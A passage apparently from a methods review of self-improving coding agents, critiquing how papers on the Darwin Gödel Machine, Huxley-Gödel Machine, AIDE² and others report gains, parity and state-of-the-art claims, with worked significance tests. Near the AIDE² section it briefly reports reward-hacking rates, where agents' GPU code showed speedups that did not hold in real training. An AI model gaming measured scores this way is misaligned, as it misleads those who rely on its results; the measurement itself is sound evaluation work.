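Wang and colleagues tested the second pair of agents again on SWE-bench Lite, leaving out the 93 of its 300 tasks that are also in SWE-bench Verified. On the remaining 207, the seed solved 34.8% and the final agent 40.1%, a gain of 5.3 points, or 11 tasks. This is the fairer measure of the gain because these tasks had no influence on which agent the run returned. The gain in points is a third smaller than on the 500 development tasks, as would happen if the run had partly overfitted to them. But the final agent solved about 15% more tasks than the seed on both sets, which suggests another explanation. Some of the less carefully checked tasks in SWE-bench Lite may be impossible for any agent, which would shrink both scores and the difference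 between them by the same factor. Eleven tasks are too few to decide between the two explanations.

### Why researchers start from weak seeds

The case against weak seeds is easy to overstate. Some questions need one.

Comparing an agent with its own starting version can show whether an agent can improve itself at all. Until recently this was an open question in practice, and answering it takes only one convincing example. A low-scoring starting version makes the example convincing, because a large gain is easy to tell apart from noise. To detect a rise from 20% to 50% at two standard errors, researchers would need to test each agent on about 20 tasks. A rise from 50% to 52% would take about 5,000 tasks, ten times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. (These figures treat the two agents' results as independent; comparing them task by task would need fewer.) A researcher who starts from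 an excellent agent and has a budget for only a few hundred tasks may be unable to prove a true improvement.

A simple seed also leaves the system free to find its own design, whereas a run that starts from an elaborate seed may use its whole budget adjusting the decisions engineers built into it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a language model with frozen weights can produce a much better agent than the one it was given by repeatedly editing and testing it. It doesn't show whether the gains continue once the agent has the standard tools, because few known methods are then left to rediscover. The second run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more informative here because it improved on a starting agent that already solved more than half the tasks.

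The other defence of weak seeds concerns comparisons between methods. Suppose methods *A* and *B* start from the same seed. The difference between their gains is

*[U(final A) − U(seed)] − [U(final B) − U(seed)] = U(final A) − U(final B)*

When two methods start from the same seed agent, the seed's score cancels out of the comparison, so a low seed can favor one method only if their seeds differ. In the first Huxley-Gödel Machine experiment, Wang and colleagues ran that method and the older Darwin Gödel Machine from the same seed on the same model. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 16.7 points and the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 13.3. The Darwin Gödel Machine had gained 30 points in the paper that introduced it, starting from nearly the same code but with a different model and a larger search. Ranking the two methods by the gains in their own papers would therefore put the older one first,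 the reverse of the result from a common seed.

### Three methods from one seed

That experiment included a third method, SICA. All three started from the same agent, which solved 24 of the 60 tasks, and each had a budget of 800 evaluations.

| Method | Score | Tasks solved | Gain in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | 30 | 6 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 32 | 8 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 34 | 10 |

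The common seed makes this comparison fair in principle, but not precise. Each method solves two more tasks than the one below it, which puts the Huxley-Gödel Machine four tasks ahead of SICA. An agent with an even chance on each of 60 tasks would solve 30 on average, but the count would typically vary by about four from one evaluation to the next. Wang and colleagues give one score per method, with no repeated runs to show how much each result varies.

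SICA didn't use its full budget either. After 360 of the 800 evaluations, it began sending the model more text than fits in its context window, and it kept failing this way without making further changes. This can be counted against SICA, since a self-improving agent should keep working after its own edits, or it can be seen as a software fault that gives little evidence about the idea behind the method. Either way, SICA reached the 30 tasks with 45% of its evaluations, and it might have reached a different number with all of them.

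The Polyglot results give the ranking some support. All three methods finished there and ranked in the same order, scoring 25.4%, 27.1% and 30.5% from a seed at 20.3%. These percentages fit 15, 16 and 18 tasks out of 59, so the margins are as small as the others. If the methods were equally good, the second benchmark would still repeat the first one's order by chance about one time in six. The ranking is therefore plausible, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over SICA is better supported than the one- and two-task gaps between neighboring methods.

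The difference in computing time is much larger. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 allocated CPU-hours for its 800 evaluations, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. On Polyglot, they used 347 and 2,385. Part of the saving comes from the Huxley-Gödel Machine's ability to create and test agents in parallel without waiting. That is more an engineering advantage than a better way of choosing what to improve, but the saving may matter more than the two-task difference to a team paying for the machines.

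Even a precise ranking of methods from one seed agent applies only to similar seeds. One method might add the standard tools quickly and then stall, while another might start slowly but be better at finding unusual improvements. The first would win from a bare seed with a small budget, but the second might win from a seed that already had the standard tools. Anyone choosing a method to improve an already good agent should want to see the ranking repeated with a good agent as the seed.

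### Reporting the seed beside an off-the-shelf scaffold

To resolve most of these difficulties, researchers should report the seed's absolute score next to the score of an off-the-shelf scaffold running the same model on the same tasks. Readers can then see how much of the gain was available from an existing scaffold, without self-improvement.

For SWE-bench, mini-SWE-agent would be an adequate baseline. The SWE-bench team makes general fixes to it but doesn't tune it for higher scores, so it is stable but weak. An agent that beats it has improved on a bare loop but may not match what engineers can build.

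The procedure has four steps.

1. *Write down the seed's score with its conditions.* These are the model and its version, the number of tasks and which ones, the time limit, and the number of attempts allowed. A "gain of 16.7 points" tells readers little until they know that the seed scored 40% on 60 tasks with GPT-5-mini and an hour per task.
2. *Run the off-the-shelf scaffold under the same conditions.* If that isn't possible, use a published score for the same model and check the details. Scores from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent, for instance, aren't necessarily comparable, because the two versions pass the model's commands to the shell in different ways.
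3. *Match the tasks.* When a published run includes results for each task, researchers can recount it on their own subset without running anything, as Zhang and colleagues did for OpenHands. Without those results, they should treat a difference of a few points as undecided.
4. *Subtract the better of the two starting points.* The part of the gain that nobody could have had by downloading a scaffold is

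*U(final) − max[U(seed), U(off-the-shelf)]*

In the second run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the final agent scored 61.4%, which was 8.2 points above the seed's 53.2%. If an off-the-shelf scaffold with GPT-5-mini scored 50% on the same tasks, the whole gain would be an improvement over what was already available. If the scaffold scored 58%, only 3.4 points of the gain would be. If it scored above 61.4%, the run would have improved its agent, but the final agent would still be worse than an existing scaffold.

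The extra evaluation costs little compared with the run itself. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks at about $350. At that rate, 200 tasks would cost roughly $1,200, or about a twentieth of the cost of their run. Smaller models can cost much less, and SWE-bench (2025) estimates that reproducing its GPT-5-mini results in mini-SWE-agent costs $18.

With the reference score included, the Darwin Gödel Machine's result could read: "With Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the agent improved from 20.0% to 50.0% on subsets of up to 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Anthropic's two-tool scaffold scored 49% with the same model on all 500 tasks."

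## Parity with human-engineered agents

Many papers claim that the final agent is as good as the agents engineers build, which means that it scores no more than a margin *δ* below a reference agent. Researchers seldom test this claim directly. They usually report two similar scores side by side, which is much weaker evidence than it looks.

### What a parity claim needs

Researchers have to compare the final agent with a specific version of a named reference agent. Human-engineered agents range from a loop with one shell tool to a product developed over years, and a final agent can match some of them and trail others. Researchers then have to run the reference agent with the same model, tasks and budget as the final agent.

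Human-engineered reference agents also need comparable tuning. A self-improvement run tests dozens or hundreds of versions, which adapts the scaffold to one model and one kind of task. An off-the-shelf reference agent gets no such tuning. Researchers can use some evaluations to adjust its prompts and settings to the model, or they can leave it unchanged and limit the claim to the agent as published.

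Held-out tasks matter more here than in a comparison of two finished agents, because a self-improvement run returns the highest scorer among many agents, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 50 agents each had a 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, the highest score would be around 64% by luck alone. The reference agent was scored only once, so its score isn't inflated this way.

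Finally, researchers should be able to defend the size of the margin they fixed in advance.

### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out two agents being equally good. A small sample rules out almost nothing, so it will show "no significant difference" between nearly any two agents. To support a claim of parity, the data must rule out the final agent being worse than the human-engineered one by more than the margin.

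The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper handles its reference agent more carefully than most papers in this field. Wang and colleagues compared their final agent with SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent from the team behind SWE-bench. No checked entry on the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard used GPT-5-mini, the model in their run. They therefore took the leading checked entry, which they identify as SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, kept its configuration, replaced the model with GPT-5-mini and ran it themselves. They also reported the seed's scores and separated out the 93 tasks that the search had already used.

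| Agent, with GPT-5-mini | All 300 tasks | 207 unseen tasks | 93 tasks used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 132 (44.0%) | 72 (34.8%) | 60 |
| SWE-agent | 143 (47.6%) | 82 (39.6%) | 61 |
| Final agent | 147 (49.0%) | 83 (40.1%) | 64 |

The final agent leads by four tasks across all 300, but three of those four come from tasks that the search had used, which leaves a lead of one on the unseen tasks. These counts are calculated from the published percentages.

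A lead of one task in 207 can't support Wang and colleagues' claims that their agent "outperforms" SWE-agent and that its edge comes from genuine design improvements. The difference between the two agents would not be statistically significant, but that doesn't show that they perform about equally. The *seed* agent solved ten fewer of the unseen tasks than SWE-agent, and that difference isn't significant either (4.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.7). If the lack of a significant difference meant parity, the run would have had parity with SWE-agent before it made any changes.

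### A non-inferiority test, step by step

The right procedure is a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data can reject the hypothesis that the final agent is worse than the reference agent by at least *δ*. The test on the 207 unseen tasks is as follows.

1. *Fix the margin and the error rate.* Take *δ* = 5 points, and accept a 2.5% risk of declaring parity when the final agent is really 5 points worse.
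2. *Take the difference in scores.* 83/207 − 82/207 is 0.5 points.
3. *Compute its standard error.* If the two results are independent, this is *√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]*, where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two scores and *n* is the number of tasks. Here it comes to 4.8 points.
4. *Find the lowest plausible difference.* For a 2.5% risk, subtract 1.96 standard errors: 0.5 − 9.4 = −8.9 points.
5. *Compare it with the margin.* Parity requires a figure above −5. The figure is −8.9, so the test does not establish parity.

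With a margin of error of 9.4 points, the final agent could be almost 9 points worse than SWE-agent or almost 10 points better. On all 300 tasks, the lowest plausible difference is −6.7 points, which is also too low to show parity, and those tasks include some that the search had used.

Step 3 is too pessimistic because both agents attempted the same tasks. If they mostly solve the same ones, luck in the choice of tasks cancels out in the difference between their scores. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the final agent solved and *c* the number that only SWE-agent solved. The difference is *(b − c)/n*, and when *b* and *c* are close its standard error is about *√(b + c)/n*. The conclusion depends on *b + c*, but the published totals give only *b − c* = 1.

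| Tasks that only one agent solved | Standard error | Lowest plausible difference | Parity at a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 of 207 | 2.2 points | −3.9 points | Yes |
| 41 of 207 | 3.1 points | −5.6 points | No |
| 99 of 207, as expected from unrelated agents | 4.8 points | −8.9 points | No |

The conclusion changes at 33 tasks. Anyone with the task-by-task results could quickly settle the question, which is a good reason for researchers to publish them.

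Even a pass at a 5-point margin would mean little here, because the seed trailed SWE-agent by 4.8 points, so an agent no better than the seed could count as SWE-agent's equal. Drug trials that compare a new drug with an established one have the same problem, and a common solution is to require the new drug to keep at least half of the old drug's advantage over a placebo. With the seed in the placebo's role, the margin would be 2.4 points. Passing would then require the two agents' results to differ on no more than nine of the 207 tasks, and two runs of the same agent would probably differ on more than that.

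A larger test would help. If two agents are equally good and disagree on a share *D* of tasks, the number of tasks that gives an 80% chance of passing is about

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · D / δ²*

With *D* = 20%, a 5-point margin requires about 630 tasks and a 2.4-point margin about 2,700. The full SWE-bench has 1,794 tasks outside the Verified set, enough for the 5-point margin. Running each agent several times on the 207 tasks would average out random variation between attempts, but not the effect of which tasks are in the set.

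Task quality also matters because impossible tasks pull the final and reference agents' scores together, which makes a real lead harder to prove but parity easier to declare. Comparing the seed with the reference agent guards against this. If a benchmark can separate those two but not the final agent from the reference agent, the tie is some evidence of parity. The 207 tasks don't clearly separate the seed from the reference agent.

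### "Human-level" with two different models

The strongest claim in the abstract of the Huxley-Gödel Machine paper is that its final agent achieved a "human-level" result. Wang and colleagues moved the agent from GPT-5-mini to the larger GPT-5 and compared it with the best checked entry on the leaderboard. The agent solved 171 of the 300 tasks (57%), and the leaderboard entry solved 170 (56.7%). On the 207 unseen tasks, the agent solved 99 and the leaderboard entry solved 100.

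The leaderboard entry is the same SWE-agent submission with Claude 4 Sonnet that supplied the configuration for the GPT-5-mini test. The model and the scaffold therefore changed together, and the difference between the scores has two parts:

*[U(final, GPT-5) − U(SWE-agent, GPT-5)] + [U(SWE-agent, GPT-5) − U(SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet)]*

Only the first bracket compares scaffolds. The second compares two models inside SWE-agent. The study did not include a run of SWE-agent with GPT-5, so neither bracket can be calculated. The choice of model has a large effect. SWE-agent solved 143 tasks with GPT-5-mini and 170 with Claude 4 Sonnet, and that 27-task difference comes from the model, apart from any differences between the local run and the leaderboard's. If GPT-5 were 5 points stronger than Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, the final agent's scaffold would be almost 5 points worse than SWE-agent's,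 despite the tie. If GPT-5 were weaker, the final agent's scaffold would be better. Running SWE-agent with GPT-5 on 300 tasks would have shown which scaffold was better.

The phrase "human-level" can also mislead, because it refers to agents that people designed, not to people writing code. Human contributors had already resolved all 300 issues in the benchmark, so 57% is far below their level.

The evidence supports the claim that, with GPT-5-mini, the final agent solved 83 of 207 unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks, compared with 82 for SWE-agent in a configuration built for Claude 4 Sonnet and 72 for the seed. The claim should include the configuration because the tuning was uneven. The final agent came from a search with 8,000 evaluations, all using GPT-5-mini, while SWE-agent was not adjusted for that model. Ten of the eleven tasks the final agent gained over its seed brought it level with SWE-agent,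 an existing scaffold.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine against OpenHands and Aider

Zhang and colleagues chose a different reference agent for each benchmark. They used OpenHands for SWE-bench Verified, which in April 2025 was the highest-scoring open-source entry that the SWE-bench team had reproduced. They used Aider for Polyglot, and Aider's developer also maintains that benchmark.

| | OpenHands, SWE-bench Verified | Aider, Polyglot |
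|---|---|---|
| Tasks compared | The search's own 200 | The search's own 50 |
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) for both agents | o3-mini for the final agent; no model named for Aider |
| Fresh run of the reference agent | Apparently not: a recount of the leaderboard run | Not stated |
| Attempts allowed | One submission | One submission; Aider's own leaderboard allows a second after test feedback |
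| Reference agent's score | 51.0% | A dotted line on a chart |
| Final agent's score | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The OpenHands comparison uses the same model and tasks for both agents, which removes the two largest sources of error. The final agent solved 100 of the 200 tasks and OpenHands solved 102, scores that Zhang and colleagues call "comparable". If the two agents' results are independent, the final agent could plausibly be as much as 10.8 points worse than OpenHands. If the agents disagree on 40 of the tasks, it could be as much as 7.2 points worse. Neither estimate rules out a deficit of more than 5 points.

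Still, this is a better case for parity than the Huxley-Gödel Machine's, because the seed agent scored 20%, about 31 points behind OpenHands, and the final agent closed nearly all of that gap. Under the half-the-advantage rule, the margin would be about 15 points, and the final agent falls well within it. That margin may be too wide, since an engineer choosing between two coding agents would hardly treat 50% and 35% as a match. The result shows that the final agent performs at a level comparable to OpenHands, but not that the two are interchangeable.

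The tasks also favor the final agent, because the run used these 200 tasks to select it, so its 50.0% score probably includes some luck. OpenHands' developers could have studied the public benchmark too, which would offset part of that advantage by an unknown amount. The budgets are also unclear, because Zhang and colleagues give no cost per task for OpenHands.

The claim about Aider is stronger, but the evidence for it is weaker. Both the paper and *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the announcement by Sakana AI, which built the system with a university laboratory, state that the final agent "far surpasses" Aider. The announcement uses the phrase for the agent's 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, but the paper's comparison uses the 50-task subset, on which the agent scored 38.0%. Without Aider's score on the full benchmark, readers can't tell by how much 30.7% surpasses it.

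The one-attempt rule matters more. Zhang and colleagues argue that one attempt is more realistic because an agent in real use never sees the hidden tests. That is reasonable, but the rule doesn't affect both agents equally. Aider's developers spent over a year testing it under the leaderboard's two-attempt rule, while the search selected its agents on one attempt. The final agent may well beat Aider with one attempt and lose to it with two. Reporting results for both agents under both rules would have shown whether the lead depends on the number of attempts.

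Two other results make it less likely that the win over Aider was luck. Three runs of the method on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 38.0% run was not unusually good. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran the search on Python tasks only and tested its best agent on the benchmark's other languages, where it still beat Aider substantially. This second result is better evidence for a lead over Aider because the tasks in those languages played no part in the selection, although the same one-attempt rule applied.

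### AIDE² against its makers' own agent

For AIDE², Srikanth and colleagues had an in-house reference agent, AIDE_human, the production agent that Weco's engineers had taken two years to develop. The team ran AIDE_human, the seed and the final agent under identical limits on four benchmarks that had no influence on the search. ALE-Bench consists of long optimization problems from programming contests, and MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. In FML-Bench, agents improve research code in areas such as privacy and causality, and in WeatherBench 2 they improve the core of a physics-based weather model.

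| Benchmark | Tasks × runs per task | Model | Limit per run | Seed | Final agent | AIDE_human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 10 × 10 | Gemini 3 Flash | $5 | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 22 × 3 | Gemini 3 Flash | $5 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench | 18 × 3 | GPT-5.4 | 100 steps | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 1 × 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $15 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

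Each benchmark has its own scale, higher scores are better on all of them, and the error bars show one standard error. The final agent has a higher average than AIDE_human on all four benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues conclude that it "matches or exceeds" AIDE_human on each, but some of these results are more trustworthy than others.

On ALE-Bench, the lead over AIDE_human is 279 points with a standard error of 36, far more than chance would explain. But AIDE_human scored slightly below the seed on this benchmark. Two years of engineering had produced no visible advantage on this kind of problem, at least with this model and budget, so beating AIDE_human was no harder than beating the seed. The result is therefore strong evidence of a gain over the seed but little evidence of parity with good engineering.

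WeatherBench 2 has the most striking gap and the least data. Srikanth and colleagues report that the final agent found the same family of changes in all three runs, while AIDE_human reached a comparable solution in at most one. AIDE_human's average of 0.404 is consistent with one run near 0.79 and two averaging 0.21. The final agent therefore seems more reliable at finding a solution that AIDE_human can also find. That would be useful, but the benchmark is a single task, and the result might reverse on another weather problem.

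FML-Bench is the most demanding test because it is the one on which AIDE_human has been compared with outside agents. AIDE_human scored above six agents that the benchmark's creators had evaluated, including OpenEvolve and two versions of The AI Scientist, though the margins at the top were small compared with the standard errors. Srikanth and colleagues left out a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, because the benchmark's creators had introduced it along with the benchmark. The final agent leads AIDE_human by 0.3 points on FML-Bench with a standard error of 1.5, so the lowest plausible difference is about −2.6. This narrowly misses the parity threshold of −2.3, which is half of AIDE_human's 4.6-point advantage over the seed, even though the best estimate is that the final agent closed the whole gap.

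The result on MLE-Bench is slightly better. The lead is 0.014 with a standard error of 0.013, so the lowest plausible difference is −0.012, which is within a margin of 0.015 (half of AIDE_human's advantage over the seed). However, three runs per task give only a rough standard error, and the usual correction for so few runs would move the lowest plausible difference to about −0.025, outside the margin. More runs on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench would do more to support the parity claim than adding another benchmark.

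The study has several strengths. AIDE_human is a maintained product that the team knew how to run, which removes the risk of a faulty installation. The researchers chose the final agent using separate tasks, so its scores on these four didn't affect the choice. Two of the benchmarks used models that the search had never tested candidates on. Every agent had the same limits, although FML-Bench capped steps instead of dollars, so agents could still spend different amounts. This probably didn't favor the final agent, because its prompts were several times shorter than AIDE_human's by the end of a run.

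The main limit is that one company built both agents, chose the seed and ran the tests. Nothing suggests the tests were unfair, but they can't show how either agent would do against a competitor's best agent, run by that competitor. AIDE_human also had to meet production constraints that the final agent didn't, and benchmark scores don't reward meeting them. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that a discovered agent is hard to interpret and would need work to fit an existing product's features and infrastructure.

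A separate test gave a similar result for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its measured score without achieving the real goal. Each agent wrote GPU code to run faster in an isolated test, and the team then measured how much of the speedup survived inside real training programs. The team counted a case as hacking if less than half of an apparent speedup survived or the code crashed. The seed hacked in 55% of 38 cases, the human-engineered AIDE_human in 39% (15 cases) and the final agent in 32% (12 cases). The final agent hacked less often than the seed, but its rate was too close to AIDE_human's to separate the two.

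### Matching an agent and matching its engineers

All of these comparisons are with a program that people finished at a particular date, for a particular purpose and with a particular model in mind. Parity with that program shows that self-improvement can reach a level that engineers have reached. It does not show whether engineers would do as well with the same time and money, which is what somebody deciding whether to pay for a run or hire a person needs to know.

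A human-engineered agent can be too easy or too hard a target. SWE-agent used a configuration written for another model, and an engineer might have added several points with GPT-5-mini in a day. AIDE_human took two years to build, while the AIDE² run took eight days. But the run also drew on those two years of work, because AIDE_human was the editor that rewrote the seed, and the seed was a stripped-down version of an earlier agent from the same company. Comparing eight days with two years therefore compares the last stage of one project with the whole of another.

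Zhang and colleagues suggest that their method may be cheaper than hiring specialists, since leading agents come from companies with full-time expert staff. Their run cost about $22,000, but they have no figure for what the engineers cost. One reason to doubt the saving is that Anthropic's simple scaffold scored 49% with the same model, and its prompt and two tools may not have taken a specialist long to write.

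A direct test of parity requires a group of engineers who do the same job as the self-improvement run under the same conditions. The engineers would start from the same seed agent, build for the same model, and see the same development tasks and scores. They would have no access to the held-out tasks, stop at a date fixed in advance, and use the same rule to choose which version to submit.

A comparison at equal cost has to specify whether the budget includes people's time. At Zhang and colleagues' estimate of $350 for a 60-task SWE-bench test, $22,000 buys 62 tests if the engineers' labor is left out, and 40 if it includes two weeks of an engineer's time at $8,000. The self-improvement run also needed people to design the loop and write the seed agent. Researchers could leave that work out as a one-off cost that later runs share, but then they should say so and report the total with and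 without it.

Comparing one engineer with one run isn't enough, because both engineers and runs vary. If the final scores in each arm had a standard deviation of 5 points, researchers would need about 21 engineers and 21 runs to estimate the difference between the arms to within 3 points. At $22,000 per engineer or run, that would cost over $900,000. Polyglot would be far cheaper, since a 60-task test with o3-mini costs about $5, and nearly all the money would go on wages.

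The researchers would also have to decide what tools the engineers may use. Barring AI coding assistants would show what people can do unaided, but few engineers work that way now. A company would probably learn more from comparing an autonomous run with an engineer who directs a coding agent, counting the agent's model costs in the engineer's budget.

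## Gains beyond the best available agent

A parity claim needs one well-chosen reference agent. The claim to beat the best agent available is harder to support, because a single stronger rival makes it false, even one the researchers had never heard of. Nobody can run every agent, so the claim covers only the declared set of rivals, *A*, on the stated date. Removing a rival from *A* can lower the highest score in the set but never raise it, so each condition that narrows the set makes the claim easier to support but weaker.

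### Which agents belong in the set

| Condition on the rivals | What it leaves out | Sentence it allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only agents that nobody outside could run on that date | "beats the best available agent as of [date]" |
| Open-source agents only | Commercial products | "beats the best open-source agent" |
| Checked scores only | Self-reported and very recent results | "beats the best agent with a checked score" |
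| Same model only | Every agent on another model | "is the best scaffold for this model" |
| Same cost only | Systems that spend more per task | "is the best agent at this cost per task" |

A commercial agent belongs in the unrestricted set if researchers could have paid to run it, even if they couldn't see its code. An agent that a company uses only internally doesn't. Leaving out closed systems can change the result of a comparison, as it would for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The paper acknowledges that its final agent trails the best closed systems on SWE-bench. The agent doesn't beat every open-source agent there either, since it solved two fewer tasks than OpenHands.

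The SWE-bench leaderboard marks runs that the benchmark's own team performed or directly checked, so researchers can use it to find checked scores. Comparing an agent only with these scores excludes some inflated results, but it also excludes honest ones that nobody has checked yet. If the final agent beats the unchecked scores too, researchers can make the stronger claim without limiting it to checked scores.

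The cost condition matters because the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard lists simple agent loops alongside systems that produce several solutions and review them. An agent that makes one attempt may perform very well for its cost and still rank below a system that makes ten.

Each of these conditions is legitimate, but together they can greatly reduce the number of competing agents. The best open-source agent with a checked score on one small model at a few cents per task may have only one or two competitors. Researchers should therefore state every condition in the sentence that makes the claim, including in the abstract.

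The claim is also about the highest expected score among available agents, but a leaderboard shows observed scores. Suppose five agents each have a 50% chance of solving each of 500 tasks. The highest of their five scores will average about 52.6%, so a sixth agent of the same quality would seem to trail the best by about 2.6 points. This bias works against the researchers making the claim. Rerunning the top few rivals on fresh tasks removes the bias and guards against the possibility that the second-placed agent is really the strongest.

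### An eight-task lead on SWE-bench Verified

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's longer run ended with an agent that solved 307 of the 500 tasks (61.4%) in the full SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues write that it surpasses the best human-designed GPT-5-mini agent on the leaderboard and ranks among the top ten checked entries across all models. They do not name that GPT-5-mini agent or give its score.

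The most likely candidate for the best available agent is mini-SWE-agent, which the SWE-bench team ran with GPT-5-mini in August 2025. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports its score as 299 tasks, or 59.8%. If no other GPT-5-mini entry scored higher, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent beat the best available agent by eight tasks.

The eight-task lead is 1.6 percentage points. The standard error of the difference would be 3.1 points if the two agents' results were independent, but it is probably smaller because both attempted the same tasks. The lead would be statistically significant only if the agents' results differed on no more than 16 of the 500 tasks, and two different scaffolds would almost certainly differ on more. The same 500 tasks had also guided the search through 8,000 evaluations, so some of the lead may come from selecting an agent that happened to do well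 on them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both human-designed and machine-designed agents may overfit the benchmark, and they describe the result as promising.

The run gained 41 tasks over its seed, but 33 of these only brought the agent level with mini-SWE-agent, a loop of about 100 lines that researchers could already download. Only the other 8 were a gain over mini-SWE-agent. The seed was a weaker version of the same design, in which the model gets only a shell.

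Changing the set of rivals changes the result:

| Rivals allowed | Highest score found among them | Position of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Checked runs on GPT-5-mini, October 2025 | mini-SWE-agent, 299 tasks | 8 tasks ahead |
| Checked runs on any model, October 2025 | At least 325 tasks, by mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5 | At least 18 tasks behind |
| Runs on GPT-5-mini, mid-November 2025 | Live-SWE-agent, 315 tasks | 8 tasks behind |

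A top-ten ranking is compatible with the second row, because up to nine agents may rank higher. The third row shows how quickly such a claim can become outdated. Wang and colleagues' paper is dated 28 October 2025, and the GPT-5-mini run on the Live-SWE-agent leaderboard is dated 15 November.

Wang and colleagues add that some of the systems below theirs run on stronger models that can cost five times as much. This compares model prices rather than the cost of solving a task. Their run allowed an agent up to five hours per task, while mini-SWE-agent stops at 250 steps or $3 and spent an average of $0.04 with GPT-5-mini. Without the final agent's average cost, it is unclear which was cheaper to run.

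The evidence supports a claim such as "With GPT-5-mini, the final agent solved 307 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks used in its search. The best checked GPT-5-mini entry we found in October 2025 solved 299, and chance could explain the difference."

### What the best scaffold leaves unsolved

Even a clear win over the best scaffold for a model doesn't show that the new agent gets the best possible performance from that model. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source agents on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. All five ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o but differed in their prompts, tools and workflows.

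The best agent solved 147 tasks, and the other four solved between 102 and 119. Together, the five solved 184 different tasks, but only 52 were solved by all of them. A new scaffold that solved 148 tasks would beat the best of the five and still leave unsolved at least 36 tasks that the same model had already solved in one of the other scaffolds.

Hao and colleagues attribute the 37-task difference between the union and the best agent to scaffold design. Some of it may be luck, because the union counts five attempts at each task and the best agent's score counts only one. Suppose one scaffold always solves 120 tasks and has an even chance of solving each of another 54. It would solve 147 on average, but five runs would together solve about 172, so repetition alone would explain 25 of the 37 tasks. Running the best agent five times and comparing its union with the original union of 184 tasks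 would show how much of the difference comes from repetition.

The model solved at least 184 tasks under one scaffold or another, which is more than the best agent's score shows. A system that combined the five agents would have difficulty reaching 184, because it would have to pick the correct patch for each task without seeing the hidden tests. A sixth scaffold might also solve tasks that the first five all missed, so 184 is not a ceiling.

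A self-improved agent could also beat every agent in the set without solving any task that was new to the set. This would happen if it solved 150 tasks, all of them among the 184. The agent could still be useful to someone who wants one good agent, but the result would be weak evidence that the run had discovered a new capability. Researchers can report how many tasks the final agent solved that no rival did, preferably over several runs of each agent.

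Hao and colleagues' own system, ReCreate, also shows how the choice of comparison agents affects a claim. They report that it consistently outperforms human-designed agents, but the human-designed agents in the comparison were three general prompting methods: asking the model to reason step by step, to consider the general principle first, or to criticize and revise its own answer. With GPT-5-mini, ReCreate beat the best of the three by about 3 of 211 Django tasks and 1 of 55 SymPy tasks from SWE-bench Verified, counts that fit the published percentages. The result supports a lead over these prompting methods but not over the best human-designed coding agents, because a coding agent such as OpenHands would have been a harder test.

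### Starting from the strongest agent

The most convincing way to show that the final agent is better than every agent in *A* is to start the run from the best of them, because any gain over the starting agent then shows this. The researchers rerun the starting agent under their own conditions, give its code to the improver, and compare the final agent with it on held-out tasks. Before publishing, they check whether a stronger agent has appeared.

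This design removes the incentive to choose a weak starting point, but it has drawbacks. Researchers need the seed agent's source code, so they can't start from the best closed agent. The gain will also usually be small, and detecting a small gain takes many tasks. An 80% chance of detecting a 3-point lead requires about 870 tasks if the two agents' results differ on a tenth of the tasks, and about 1,740 if they differ on a fifth. However, an agent and its edited descendant share most of their code, so their results should differ less often than those of two unrelated agents.

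Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this design in *Hyperagents*. The task, taken from IMO-GradingBench, was to grade solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They started from ProofAutoGrader, a grader that the benchmark's developers had published with it. The improver came from an earlier run on other tasks. After 200 iterations, the best agent matched human experts' grades on 70.0% of the test tasks, compared with 67.0% for ProofAutoGrader.

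The same system also ran from a bare starting agent that scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format. After 200 iterations, five such runs had a median score of 61.0%. That 61-point gain still left the agent below ProofAutoGrader, which the other agent passed with a 3-point gain.

Three points is a thin margin on a small test set, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues evaluated both graders again on all 1,000 graded solutions in IMO-GradingBench. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. If the two graders' results were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.3 to 8.3 points. If the graders differed on only a fifth of the solutions, it would run from about 1.2 to 6.8. The second interval is more plausible because one grader was built from the other, so the improvement is probably real. However, the full benchmark includes tasks the run used for training and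 validation, which could make the gain look larger than it would be on new problems.

The gain also depends on the measure. The mean absolute error, the average distance between the agent's grade and the expert's, fell only slightly, from 0.178 to 0.175. The new agent gave the exact grade more often, but its wrong grades were off by an average of 0.44, compared with 0.41 for ProofAutoGrader (each agent's mean absolute error divided by its share of wrong grades). The new agent is therefore the better choice for getting exact grades, but may not be for avoiding large mistakes.

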